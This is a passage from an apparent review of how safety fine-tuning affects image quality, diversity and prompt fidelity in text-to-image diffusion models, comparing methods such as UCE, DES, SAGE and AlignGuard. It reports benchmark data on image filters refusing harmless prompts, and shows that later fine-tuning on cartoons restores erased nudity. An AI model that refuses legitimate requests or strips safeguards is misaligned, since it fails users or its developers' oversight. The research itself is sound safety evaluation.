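A few extra points of FID after safety fine-tuning are therefore hard to interpret. A model trained with a human-preference reward may well draw cleaner, more centred pictures, which alone would raise its FID. Conversely, in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024), both FID and CLIPScore improved after the researchers erased the Eiffel Tower, although nothing in their method was meant to improve the model. They concluded that the measures were unsuitable.

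### Nudity erasure on the same test

Kumar and colleagues used the same 3,000 COCO prompts to compare several models with nudity erased. The last column, from a separate table in their paper, gives the share of images generated from I2P's sexual prompts that the classifier Q16 flagged.

| Model | FID | CLIPScore | Unsafe images, sexual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 37.35 | 0.313 | 60.2% |
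| UCE | 37.41 | 0.311 | 25.5% |
| SPM | 38.05 | 0.312 | 52.5% |
| FMN | 38.10 | 0.311 | 59.1% |
| ESD | 40.73 | 0.303 | 35.0% or 40.2%, depending on the version |
| SalUn | 70.96 | 0.282 | – |
| Scissorhands | 172.88 | 0.223 | – |
| EraseDiff | 307.70 | 0.179 | 49.8% |

All of these methods try to remove nudity, and the measured damage ranges from none to an almost unusable model. At the bottom of the table, FID rises from 37 to 308 and CLIPScore falls by more than 40%. The pictures are ruined, so FID's ambiguity hardly matters there. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) also concludes that the many criticisms of FID do not make it useless.

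Methods that did more damage to the model did not necessarily make it safer. UCE more than halved the share of unsafe images with no measurable loss, while EraseDiff severely damaged the model and still left about half the images unsafe. That last figure should be treated with some caution, because the two EraseDiff results may come from different versions of the model and Q16 may also flag badly distorted pictures as unsafe. A low FID can also mean that a method did very little. FMN, for example, preserved the model's quality but also nearly all of its unsafe images.

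Kumar and colleagues do not explain the wide range. One plausible reason is that the methods change different amounts of the network. UCE edits only the cross-attention matrices that process text. SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff come from research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a network forget part of its training data, and can alter weights across much of the denoiser. Settings also matter. ESD did about five times as much damage to unrelated objects at its strongest setting as at its weakest, so each row shows one version of a method rather than its best possible result.

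The same table has SafeDiffusion-R1 at 52.28, between ESD and SalUn.

### FID values from different papers

FID values from different papers cannot be used to rank the methods, because they vary widely even for the same base model. Kumar and colleagues report an FID of 37.35 for Stable Diffusion v1.4 in one experiment and 90.91 in another. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an FID of 69.8 in the AlignGuard paper and 14.6 in Lee and Kim's, though both teams compared it with COCO. These gaps are far larger than most of the losses researchers attribute to safety fine-tuning.

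Much of the difference comes from the number of images. The covariance matrix of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and 3,000 images are far too few to estimate them well. The errors make two sets look further apart than they are. When Chen compared real images with other real images, for which the true distance is zero, FID fell from 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set to 1.99 with 25,000, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of images.

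Using the same number of pictures for every model does not fully remove the bias in FID. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) showed that the size of the bias depends on the model, so one model can beat another simply because its bias is smaller. The paper recommends computing FID for several sample sizes and extrapolating to infinitely many pictures. An alternative is KID, introduced in *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), which uses the same features but does not have this bias. With AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID rose by only 1.2 points on 3,000 captions, which a difference in bias could explain.

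The choice of software can also change FID greatly, because programs shrink images in slightly different ways before Inception processes them (*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, 2021).

Even the ranking of methods can differ between studies. Kumar and colleagues found a lower (better) FID for UCE than for ESD, 37.41 compared with 40.73. But *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 21.0 for UCE and 19.3 for ESD after erasing single concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The most reliable comparison is between a fine-tuned model and its own base model in the same experiment.

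### Aesthetic scores and human ratings

FID does not directly measure what people like. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) notes that it agreed reasonably well with human judgements in earlier studies. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reports that later work by Stein and colleagues found cases of poor agreement, such as pictures of faces, where FID rated diffusion models lower than people did.

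Safety researchers often supplement FID with networks that predict human ratings. *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports several such scores for T2I-SPO, whose formulas and main results match those of SC-DPO. Unlike PickScore, the aesthetic score in the table does not depend on the prompt. All the models are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and all the prompts are harmless.

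| Score | Base model | RECE | AlignGuard | T2I-SPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic, Pick-a-Pic | 5.43 | 5.36 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Aesthetic, HPD | 5.60 | 5.54 | 5.63 | 5.60 |
| Aesthetic, DrawBench | 5.22 | 5.24 | 5.28 | 5.27 |
| PickScore, Pick-a-Pic | 20.5 | 20.3 | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| PickScore, HPD | 20.8 | 20.7 | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| PickScore, DrawBench | 21.1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 21.0 |

AlignGuard's pictures scored at least as high as the base model's on the aesthetic score, but its PickScore fell on all three sets, and its ImageReward score fell too. Both of these measures take the prompt into account, which suggests that the pictures remained attractive but matched their prompts less well. A single combined measure, such as the Unified Alignment Score that Ruan and colleagues propose, would not show this.

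The preference formula σ(r⁺ − r⁻) converts a PickScore difference into how often people would choose the higher-scoring picture. A gap of 0.4, as on Pick-a-Pic, means people would choose the base model's picture over AlignGuard's roughly 60% of the time, while a gap of 0.1 means about 52%.

T2I-SPO scored higher than the base model on ImageReward, which Ruan and colleagues present as evidence that safety need not reduce quality. But its PickScore was 0.1 lower than the base model's on every set, even though PickScore supplied the quality half of its training labels. Overall appeal probably hardly changed. RECE, which edits weights directly, lowered ImageReward on all three sets, for example from 0.161 to 0.071 on Pick-a-Pic.

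These scores are predictions, and a network trained to predict what people generally like may miss a defect that any person would notice. The papers on AlignGuard, SC-DPO and SafeDiffusion-R1 do not report human ratings of quality.

### Damage to human bodies

Most of these methods remove nudity, and a nude has the same anatomy as a swimmer or a runner, so visible faults are most likely to appear in pictures of people. Ruan and colleagues warn that suppressing nudity may impair a model's ability to draw skin texture and muscle definition, but they do not measure this.

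On the sexual prompts from I2P, NudeNet detected 43 bare feet in the base model's pictures, 14 with AlignGuard, 7 with T2I-SPO and 5 each with UCE and RECE. Bare feet are not a safety problem in themselves, so the safety methods affected more than the body parts they targeted. The models may have drawn shoes, cropped the pictures or left people out. All of these prompts were sexual, so the counts do not show what happens when a user asks for a family walking on a beach.

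Kumar and colleagues compared pictures from several models side by side and described distorted or inconsistent structure with EraseDiff and Scissorhands, blurred details and unnatural textures with ESD and FMN, and overly smooth, less realistic pictures with UCE and AdvUnlearn. UCE's FID was almost the same as the base model's, so either FID does not capture the damage or the damage was confined to forbidden requests, where it matters less. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because it used only three prompts, all with explicit or sensitive content, and the researchers were judging their own method against its rivals.

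FID is poor at detecting such faults. Most of ImageNet's classes are animals and objects, so Inception could learn to classify them without learning how many fingers a hand has. A better test would use prompts for clothed people in difficult poses, such as a yoga class or two people shaking hands. The base model and the fine-tuned model would generate images from the same prompts and seeds, and people who did not know which model made which image would count the malformed limbs, hands and faces.

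### Why training narrows the output

Reward-based training favours the highest-scoring pictures over a range of good ones, because the average reward is highest when a model draws only its best-scoring picture for each prompt. A Kullback–Leibler penalty prevents this extreme. As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal distribution then multiplies each picture's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r / β), where r is the picture's reward and β is the weight of the penalty.

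In practice, safe pictures differ in reward, so training can change their proportions and reduce their variety. If they all had exactly the same reward, training would make unsafe pictures rarer and leave the safe ones in their old proportions, as varied as before.

Suppose the prompt is "a person at a swimming pool", and the base model draws women and men equally often, all in ordinary swimwear. The reward is 1 minus a classifier's unsafe score, which in this made-up example is 0.20 for every picture of a woman and 0.05 for every picture of a man. Training then reduces the women's share from 50% to 18% with β = 0.1, or to 5% with β = 0.05. Each remaining picture is harmless and may look perfect, so neither a safety test nor a quality score would reveal the change, although a user who generated 20 pictures would notice it.

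Training on preference pairs has the same theoretical optimum, so it can narrow the output in the same way. GRPO may narrow it further by magnifying small differences in reward. The penalty in SafeDiffusion-R1 does not stop a gradual loss of variety over many rounds.

### Measuring variety

Researchers have several ways to measure diversity directly:

- Recall is the share of real photographs whose features lie close to those of some generated picture. It falls when a model stops drawing whole kinds of scene. With one picture per caption, it mainly reflects variety across prompts.
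- LPIPS between seeds is the average difference between pictures of the same prompt. Higher values mean more variety, but distorted pictures also differ from one another, so damage can raise the score.
- The Vendi score estimates how many truly different pictures a set contains.

To compute the Vendi score for n pictures, a researcher fills an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. With λᵢ as the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

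exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all n pictures are identical and n if no two have anything in common. In the swimming pool example, suppose the similarity measure counted all pictures of women as identical, all pictures of men as identical, and the two groups as completely different. The base model would then score 2.0, and the fine-tuned model would score 1.6 with β = 0.1 and 1.2 with β = 0.05. A real similarity measure would be less clear-cut, and the choice of measure strongly affects the score.

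Chen proposes a test, ZID, that measures whether generated pictures are less or more spread out than real ones. When he raised the guidance scale of two generators, DiT-XL/2 and SiT-XL/2, the test correctly identified the loss of variety. FID has no sign, so it cannot distinguish less spread from more.

### Changing the penalty

A different penalty might preserve more variety. Sun, Xia and colleagues tested several in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization* (AAAI 2025). They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for human preferences rather than safety, so their results are only indirect evidence about safety fine-tuning.

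All the penalties they tested have the form

D = E[f(x)], with x = p_θ / p_ref

where the average is over pictures from the reference model, and x is how many times more likely the trained model makes a picture. The function f determines which changes are expensive. As an illustration, the last column shows the penalty for a model that stops drawing half of its pictures and draws the other half twice as often.

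| Penalty | f(x) | Cost of dropping half the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler (the usual one) | x log x | 0.69 |
| Forward Kullback–Leibler | −log x | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | x log[2x/(x + 1)] + log[2/(x + 1)] | 0.43 |

The usual penalty is fairly small even when the generator stops producing some pictures completely, while the forward version prevents this. The Jensen–Shannon value looks lower partly because this formula penalizes small changes half as much as the usual one. With β doubled to compensate, the penalty for dropping half the pictures would be 0.86, which is more than under the usual formula.

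Sun and colleagues generated pictures for 400 prompts and measured appeal and diversity. Content similarity is the CLIP similarity between pairs of pictures, so lower values mean more variety. The α-divergence is a family between the two Kullback–Leibler versions, and its row shows the setting with the most variety on both measures.

| Model | ImageReward | Content similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
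| Base model | 0.173 | 0.799 | 0.631 |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler | 0.619 | 0.846 | 0.609 |
| Forward Kullback–Leibler | 0.551 | 0.844 | 0.620 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.6 | 0.491 | 0.839 | 0.639 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.631 | 0.847 | 0.620 |

Every trained model's pictures were more alike in content than the base model's, with similarity rising by about 0.04 to 0.05. The choice of penalty made little difference, as the trained models differed from one another by less than 0.01. By pixel-based measures, however, the pictures became more varied after training. Sun and colleagues conclude that the main subjects became less varied while details and structures became richer.

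They recommend the Jensen–Shannon penalty as the best compromise, mainly because it scored highest on all four measures of appeal. The evidence for this is weak, because its lead over the usual penalty on ImageReward was 0.012, while scores varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.94. Compared with the usual penalty, its content similarity was slightly worse and its LPIPS slightly better. If the team used the same β throughout, part of the difference could also arise because the Jensen–Shannon формula penalizes small changes less. The α-divergence with α = 0.6 preserved the most variety but had the lowest ImageReward of all the trained models, so the conflict between appeal and variety remained.

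### Diversity in safety-tuned models

Few studies directly measure diversity after safety fine-tuning, fewer than measure any other part of utility. The clearest measurement is for AlignGuard, which lowered LPIPS (perceptual distance) between outputs by 0.03 on SDXL and left it unchanged on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The drop on SDXL is similar in size to the one Sun and colleagues found with the usual penalty, but the two cannot be compared directly. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts at 0.71 in one paper and 0.63 in the other, so the test conditions differed.

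The gap in evidence on diversity may be partly due to convention. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes preserving a model's general abilities in terms of image quality and how well images match prompts. After erasure, a model can do well on both and still produce nearly the same image each time it is asked for a swimmer.

Newer base models may already have lost some diversity before any safety fine-tuning. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes reduced diversity as a known problem of reward-driven fine-tuning, and reports that Stability AI applied Diffusion-DPO to the large base models of Stable Diffusion 3. Comparing such a model with its safety-tuned version would measure only the loss added by safety tuning.

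## Loss of prompt fidelity

Safety fine-tuning can cause errors such as showing two bottles when the user asked for three, even when the prompt has nothing to do with sex or violence. An image with such an error can still be sharp, attractive and different for every seed. Few safety papers test for these errors directly. Yousaf and colleagues list the utility metrics used for twelve methods. Eleven were evaluated with FID, which doesn't take the prompt into account, and eleven with CLIPScore, which is poor at detecting this kind of mistake.

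### Why CLIPScore can stay level

CLIPScore encodes the prompt and the image as one vector each, then measures the angle between them. These vectors capture the general subject well but represent numbers and relations poorly. CLIP learned by matching images with their captions among many alternatives, and it could usually find the right caption for a photograph of bottles without counting them.

The link between an attribute and its object is also weak. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes earlier research suggesting that CLIP often treats a sentence as an unordered collection of objects and attributes. If it did so completely, then for the prompt "three green bottles on a wooden table" it would give a picture of three wooden bottles on a green table the same score as a correct picture.

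CLIPScore matches human judgement less closely than TIFA and GenEval do. In *TIFA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well 800 generated images matched their prompts. CLIPScore's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.33, and TIFA's was 0.60. In *GenEval*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) collected 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images. CLIPScore agreed with the annotators on whether an image was correct 80% of the time and GenEval 83%, while pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time. CLIPScore was slightly better than GenEval on single objects and colours but 22 points worse on counting. *GenExam* (2025) found that CLIPScore also failed to capture whether GPT-Image-1, a newer generator, had drawn exam-style pictures correctly.

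Safety-tuned models can also lose more prompt fidelity than CLIPScore shows. On T2I-CompBench++, another fidelity benchmark, the AdvUnlearn text encoder lowered Stable Diffusion v1.4's score for generating the right number of objects from 0.45 to 0.21. CLIPScore on the same benchmark fell only from 0.31 to 0.29.

### How TIFA and GenEval check a picture

TIFA breaks the prompt into parts and checks each one separately. For "a photo of three dogs", it works as follows:

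1. A language model, GPT-3, extracts elements such as "three" and "dogs" and gives each a category, here counting and animals.
2. It writes two questions for each element. For "three", they are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with a choice of answers.
3. A second language model answers the questions from the text of the prompt alone, and the procedure drops any question on which the two models disagree.
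4. A vision model answers the remaining questions from the image, and the score is the share it answers correctly.

The benchmark has 4,081 prompts, about half of them COCO captions, and 25,829 questions. Of the questions, 7,854 are about objects, 986 about counting and 911 about food, but only 69 are about shape, so a single answer changes the shape score by 1.4 points.

TIFA's accuracy depends on its vision model. mPLUG, the model Hu and colleagues recommended in 2023, gave the same answer as people to 84.5% of the questions, and even real photographs did not get perfect scores for their own captions. *DynEval* (2026) shows examples of inaccurate TIFA scores, though it does so to promote a rival measure.

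GenEval uses an object detector, instead of questions, to find the objects in an image and their positions. Its 553 prompts follow simple templates, such as "a photo of four [objects]", with objects from COCO's 80 classes. To check a colour, the program cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey and has CLIP choose among 11 colours. CLIP is adequate here because it only has to describe one object at a time. An image counts as correct only if it matches everything in the prompt. The detector has trouble with overlapping objects of the same kind and with clip art.

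This checking has become less reliable as generators have improved. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, argue that fixed judges fail to keep up with newer models, and they measured an error of up to 17.7% for current ones. *EPIC* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct. Systems built on newer generators also score close to the maximum, with *RAISE* (2026) reaching 0.94 compared with about 0.42 for Stable Diffusion v1.4. GenEval is still reasonable for Stable Diffusion v1.4, because Ghosh and colleagues validated it on generators of similar quality. On a current generator, the judge's errors could hide a small loss of prompt fidelity from safety fine-tuning.

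### The July 2026 comparison

In July 2026, Yousaf and colleagues published the fullest comparison of fidelity after safety training. They tested eight existing methods and their own, SAGE, on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using publicly available weights for the existing methods. Each model generated one image per TIFA prompt, with 50 denoising steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. A newer vision-language model, Qwen-3-32B, answered the TIFA questions, so the scores are not comparable with those from 2023.

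CLIPScore and FID come from 10,000 images generated from COCO captions. The attack success rate is the average over four sets of adversarial prompts and the sexual prompts from I2P.

| Method | TIFA | GenEval, four tasks | CLIPScore × 100 | FID | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.3 | 60.8 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 59.8 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 56.2 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1% |
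| Safe Latent Diffusion (runtime guidance) | 73.9 | 58.4 | 25.5 | 21.85 | 59.8% |
| DES | 71.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 46.7 | 24.6 | 21.69 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 54.2 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 62.6 | 36.2 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 7.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.7 | 39.5 | 22.4 | 32.31 | 35.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 39.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1% |

DES is the clearest case of a misleading FID. Its FID improved from 17.23 to 16.23, while its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, a relative loss of 6.2%. Most of its category scores fell by between one and six points, but food fell from 84.1 to 71.1. Yousaf and colleagues report this drop as 13.0%, but it is 13.0 percentage points, or 15.5% of the base score. That is about 118 more wrong answers out of 911, far too many to be due to chance. MACE, Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP also lost the most on food, at 26 to 29 points, and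 Yousaf and colleagues do not explain why.

Yousaf and colleagues conclude that FID and CLIPScore together create an "illusion of high utility". Their table supports this for FID but only partly for CLIPScore, which puts all ten models in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between DES and Safe Latent Diffusion. CLIPScore doesn't show which kinds of prompt are affected, and it obscures the size of the loss, because a one-point drop looks negligible but corresponds to roughly four points of TIFA here. A reader who knew this scale could have suspected from CLIPScore alone that DES reduced prompt fidelity.

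Fidelity also falls on GenEval, but the methods rank differently. RECE lost 2.0% on TIFA, only a third as much as DES, but 7.6% on GenEval, slightly more than DES's 6.8%. MACE did worst, with correct colours falling from 73.4% to 36.4% and correct pairs of objects from 34.9% to 8.8%. The team left out GenEval's tasks on position and on the colours of two objects because the base model almost always fails them. The comparison therefore shows little about the hardest prompts, on which a better generator could lose more fidelity.

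Scores for single GenEval tasks are fairly noisy. For the same base model, Kumar and colleagues reported 31.6% on counting and 39.7% on two objects, while Yousaf and colleagues reported 36.9% and 34.9%. The average over the four tasks is about 61% in both papers, so it is more reliable than the score for any one task. SafeDiffusion-R1 improved on GenEval while other methods generally declined, but its training included prompts much like GenEval's.

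Prompt fidelity fell more on long prompts. On 100 harmless prompts averaging 66 words, with GPT-4o as the judge, the base model scored 56.1, SAGE 53.0, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. DES lost about a fifth of the base score, more than three times its relative loss on TIFA, whose prompts average about ten words. A long prompt contains more details that a generator can get wrong, and users often write long prompts.

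### Safer models are not always less faithful

At least for sexual content on this model, the loss of prompt fidelity depends far more on the method than on how safe it makes the model. Safe-CLIP lost 21.2% of its TIFA score, the most of any method in the table, and attacks on it still succeeded 38.1% of the time. RECE lost 2.0% and had an attack success rate of 18.1%. AdvUnlearn was the safest, with an attack success rate of 0.4%, but lost 17.3% of its TIFA score. DES was almost as safe and lost about a third as much.

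Safe-CLIP's result needs some caution because the model was trained on many kinds of harm besides the one tested here, and because the size of its loss may depend on the version of Stable Diffusion tested. In their appendix, Yousaf and colleagues list a CLIPScore of 22.3 for Safe-CLIP on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 25.7 on v1.5, although both use the same text encoder. The scores of DES and AdvUnlearn differ by only 0.1 between the two versions. If the higher figure is representative, Safe-CLIP's loss of fidelity could be much smaller than 21.2%.

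Concept erasure can also move an attribute to the wrong object. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tested this with prompts that combine an erased object, a preserved object and an attribute. After RECE's edit, the attribute appeared with the erased object in about 24% of cases, as intended, but with the preserved object in about 57%. In one example with a couch and a donut, the edited models failed to remove the couch and made the donut large. CLIPScore would hardly change, because the picture still contains a couch, a donut and something large.

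### Semantic collapse

Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss of prompt fidelity in text-encoder methods to semantic collapse, in which the embeddings of harmless prompts contract and their nearest neighbours change. They measure the contraction and the change in neighbours separately.

For B harmless prompts with embeddings z⁽ⁱ⁾ of length 1 and average z̄, the spread is

S = (1/B) · Σ ‖z⁽ⁱ⁾ − z̄‖²

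and the spread ratio is the value after safety training divided by the value before. Take two embeddings at an angle of 90 degrees. Their average lies halfway between them, and the squared distance from each embedding to it is 0.50, so the spread is 0.50. If training reduces the angle to 78.5 degrees, the spread falls to 0.40 and the ratio is 0.80. That is the ratio the team measured for DES. AdvUnlearn's was about 0.71.

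The second measure compares the K nearest neighbours of each prompt before and after training:

J = (neighbours in both lists) / (neighbours in either list)

With K = 5, a prompt that keeps four of its five neighbours has J = 4/6, or 0.67, and one that keeps three has J = 3/7, or 0.43. The average J for DES was 0.52.

The first evidence linking semantic collapse to the loss of fidelity is DES's results by category. Food had the lowest spread ratio, 0.68, and the largest fall in TIFA. Across the categories, the fall in TIFA had a correlation of −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbour overlap. These correlations are strong, but they come from one model and only about a dozen data points, one of which rests on 69 questions. A third factor, such as how far each embedding has moved from its original position, could produce both correlations.

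The comparison between methods is less convincing. The neighbour overlap was 0.50 for AdvUnlearn and 0.52 for DES, yet AdvUnlearn lost almost three times as much TIFA. Spread fits the losses better, but only four of the existing methods in the comparison retrain the text encoder. MACE, which edits the denoiser and leaves the encoder alone, lost 18.0%, so semantic collapse can't be the only cause of lost fidelity. A perfect score on both measures wouldn't guarantee a working model either. If training rotated all the embeddings together, their distances and neighbours would stay the same, but the frozen denoiser would receive vectors that no longer mean what they did.

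### SAGE: preserving the arrangement

A better test of the explanation is to prevent the collapse and see whether fidelity returns. SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization) does this by adding two losses to those of DES. The total is

L = L_safe + λᵤ · L_util + λₛ · L_spread + λₗ · L_local

The first two terms come from DES. They move unsafe prompts to their destinations and hold each harmless prompt near its old position, which also prevents the rotation just described.

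The spread loss is

L_spread = max(0, S₀ − S)

where S₀ is the spread under the original encoder. If S₀ is 0.50 and S is 0.40, the loss is 0.10. If S is 0.55, the loss is zero, so the embeddings may spread out but not contract. A version that penalised changes in both directions did worse, with an attack success rate of 2.4% compared with 1.1% in a smaller test.

The local loss finds the 15 nearest neighbours of each harmless prompt under the original encoder and calculates the similarity of each pair before and after training. It then rescales both sets of similarities to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written s̃₀ and s̃, and averages their product over all the pairs:

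L_local = 1 − average of (s̃ · s̃₀)

This loss is 1 minus the correlation between the old and new similarities. If "three golden retrievers" was closer to "three dogs" than to "two golden retrievers", the loss favors keeping that order. Because correlation ignores scale, the loss does not detect a uniform contraction. If every similarity s became 0.5 + 0.5s, the correlation would still be perfect although the spread had halved, so the first loss is also needed.

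Preserving the original arrangement of embeddings can also preserve a way to generate forbidden images. SAGE therefore adds the embedding of "nudity" to the new embeddings before calculating their similarities. Without this step, the success rate of the Ring-A-Bell attack rose from 2.8% to 14.0%.

Yousaf and colleagues tested each loss separately:

| Losses added to DES | TIFA | CLIPScore × 100 | FID | Attack success rate |
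|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0% |
| Spread | 74.5 | 26.2 | 15.74 | 1.1% |
| Local | 76.0 | 26.2 | 15.99 | 1.7% |
| Both (SAGE) | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2% |

Adding either loss term restores most of the fidelity that DES had lost. This is stronger evidence than the correlations that contraction causes the damage, but it isn't proof, because both terms also keep the new encoder more like the old one in general. The local loss alone gave slightly higher fidelity than the two together. With both, the score for food prompts was 83.5, close to the base model's 84.1.

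SAGE's TIFA score of 75.4 is only 1.2% below the base model's, and attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time. No other method in the comparison came close to matching both results. But Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, who developed SAGE, also ran the comparison, and they chose the number of neighbours using samples from the same prompt sets as the final safety test. The attack success rate was 1.1% with 15 neighbours, 3.3% with 20, 1.4% with 50 and 4.1% with 75. This irregular pattern suggests that chance affects each training run, so the safety differences between SAGE, DES and AdvUnlearn are probably too small to matter. The researchers offer the trained text encoder for download on SAGE's Hugging Face model page, so others can repeat the tests.

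The main model was also trained on only one principle, using DES's training pairs on sexual content. In an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the team added DES's pairs on violence and illegal activity. Unsafe images fell to an average of 1.4% across six other categories of I2P, but CLIPScore fell from 26.5 to 24.9. The paper gives no TIFA score for this version. In the main comparison, models with a CLIPScore near 24.9 had lost between 6% and 8% of their TIFA score, so training on a broader set of principles may reduce prompt fidelity several times more than the headline figure suggests.

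SAGE also reduced prompt fidelity more on Stable Diffusion v2.1 than on v1.4. TIFA fell by 3.4 points on v2.1, from 79.1 to 75.7, compared with 0.9 points on v1.4. AlignGuard had a similar score on v2.1, 75.9, but attacks succeeded against it 36.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% against SAGE. Stable Diffusion v2.1 is from 2022, and the paper has no results for SDXL, FLUX or any later generator.

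### Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones

Safety training is most likely to reduce fidelity to prompts for a breast-screening leaflet, a Renaissance nude or a news picture of a bombed street. TIFA's prompts mostly describe ordinary scenes, so its average score could hide a serious loss on these subjects.

A filter can fail these users by refusing the request or returning a black image, which they can see. A safety-tuned generator nearly always returns a picture, but it may leave out or replace what the user wanted, as when DRaFT's model drew swimsuits without anyone in them. Researchers have measured the first problem, called over-refusal, more thoroughly than the second.

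*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 4,600 harmless prompts that sound harmful, in nine categories. A language model wrote them, mostly by adapting harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse. One asks for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in Minecraft. The team kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused, so the refusal rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary requests. The team then tested four generators, one of them in two forms, on 1,800 of these prompts and 1,785 harmful counterparts.

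| Generator | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused, sexual category | Harmless prompts refused, violence category | Harmful prompts with a safe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 68.0% | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3, programming interface | 18.5% | 34.0% | 15.0% | 67.4% |
| DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 36.5% | 34.0% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 62.0% | 86.5% | 62.2% |
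| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an image filter | 2.0% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 19.5% |

Generators that handled harmful prompts more safely generally refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. But DALL-E 3, accessed through its API, was safer than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and also refused fewer harmless prompts. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a text filter based on a language model, which is probably better than a keyword list at recognising context. Some refusals still made little sense. Among prompts about illegal activity, FLUX1.1 Pro and the ChatGPT version of DALL-E 3 refused more harmless prompts than harmful ones. A prompt for a video game about heroin smuggling was refused, while one for a realistic scene of smugglers planning their routes was accepted.

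Filters caused these refusals. Cheng and colleagues left out models with safety fine-tuning because such methods usually address only isolated problems. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's filter blocked 3.0% of the harmful prompts, but 19.5% had a safe result, so the generator itself drew something harmless in about one case in six. This could reflect its training data, its developer's safety measures or a failure to follow the prompt. The benchmark does not check whether pictures for harmless prompts show what the user asked for, so a model that replaced the bombed street with a sunny one without telling the user would get a perfect score for not refusing.

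Filters can also affect scores on the usual measures of utility. According to *SPOT* (2026), a filter that blocks too many harmless prompts may still have a good CLIPScore on the prompts it allows, but its FID gets worse because the remaining pictures no longer represent the whole set. A poor score for a complete system may therefore come from the filter rather than the weights.

The closest equivalent for changes to the weights is the pinpoint-ness test in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024). For each of 33 erased concepts, the team takes the 100 dictionary words that CLIP scores as most similar, generates ten pictures of each word and counts how many match it. For example, a model should still be able to draw Minnie Mouse after Mickey Mouse is erased. Only three of the 33 concepts concern unsafe content. A second test checks whether the model still draws the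 rest of a prompt when it removes the forbidden part, but the team did not apply this test to unsafe content because such content tends to influence the whole prompt.

A direct test would run OVERT's prompts through a base model and its safety-tuned version, with no filter on either, then use TIFA's questions to check whether the images still show the sensitive but acceptable element. SAGE would be a good candidate because it keeps the term from DES that relaxes the protection of harmless prompts close to "nudity". Its loss on a breast-screening leaflet or a Renaissance nude could therefore be well above the 1.2% it lost on TIFA as a whole.

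## Later fine-tuning and changes to the principles

People who download an image generator often fine-tune it to teach it a drawing style, a product or a face. This further training can remove the generator's safeguards by accident, and someone can also use it to remove them on purpose. In either case, the developer would have given up image quality and prompt fidelity for safeguards that lasted only until the next training run.

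### Nudity returns after training on cartoons

In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured this loss on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They first removed nudity with ESD or with SDD, a related method that trains the denoiser to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt. They then fine-tuned each model for 5,000 steps on one of three sets of harmless illustrations: Pokémon characters, pictures from the manga Naruto, or 1,000 drawings from Danbooru, a website for Japanese-style art. They left out explicit drawings and checked the rest by hand, though some from Danbooru are mildly suggestive.

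The table gives the share of images in which NudeNet found exposed body parts, averaged over four sets of explicit or suggestive prompts. "Detached" refers to the team's remedy, described below.

| Safety training | Before fine-tuning | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, all weights | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
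| ESD, LoRA | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| ESD, LoRA detached | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.3% | 8.5% |
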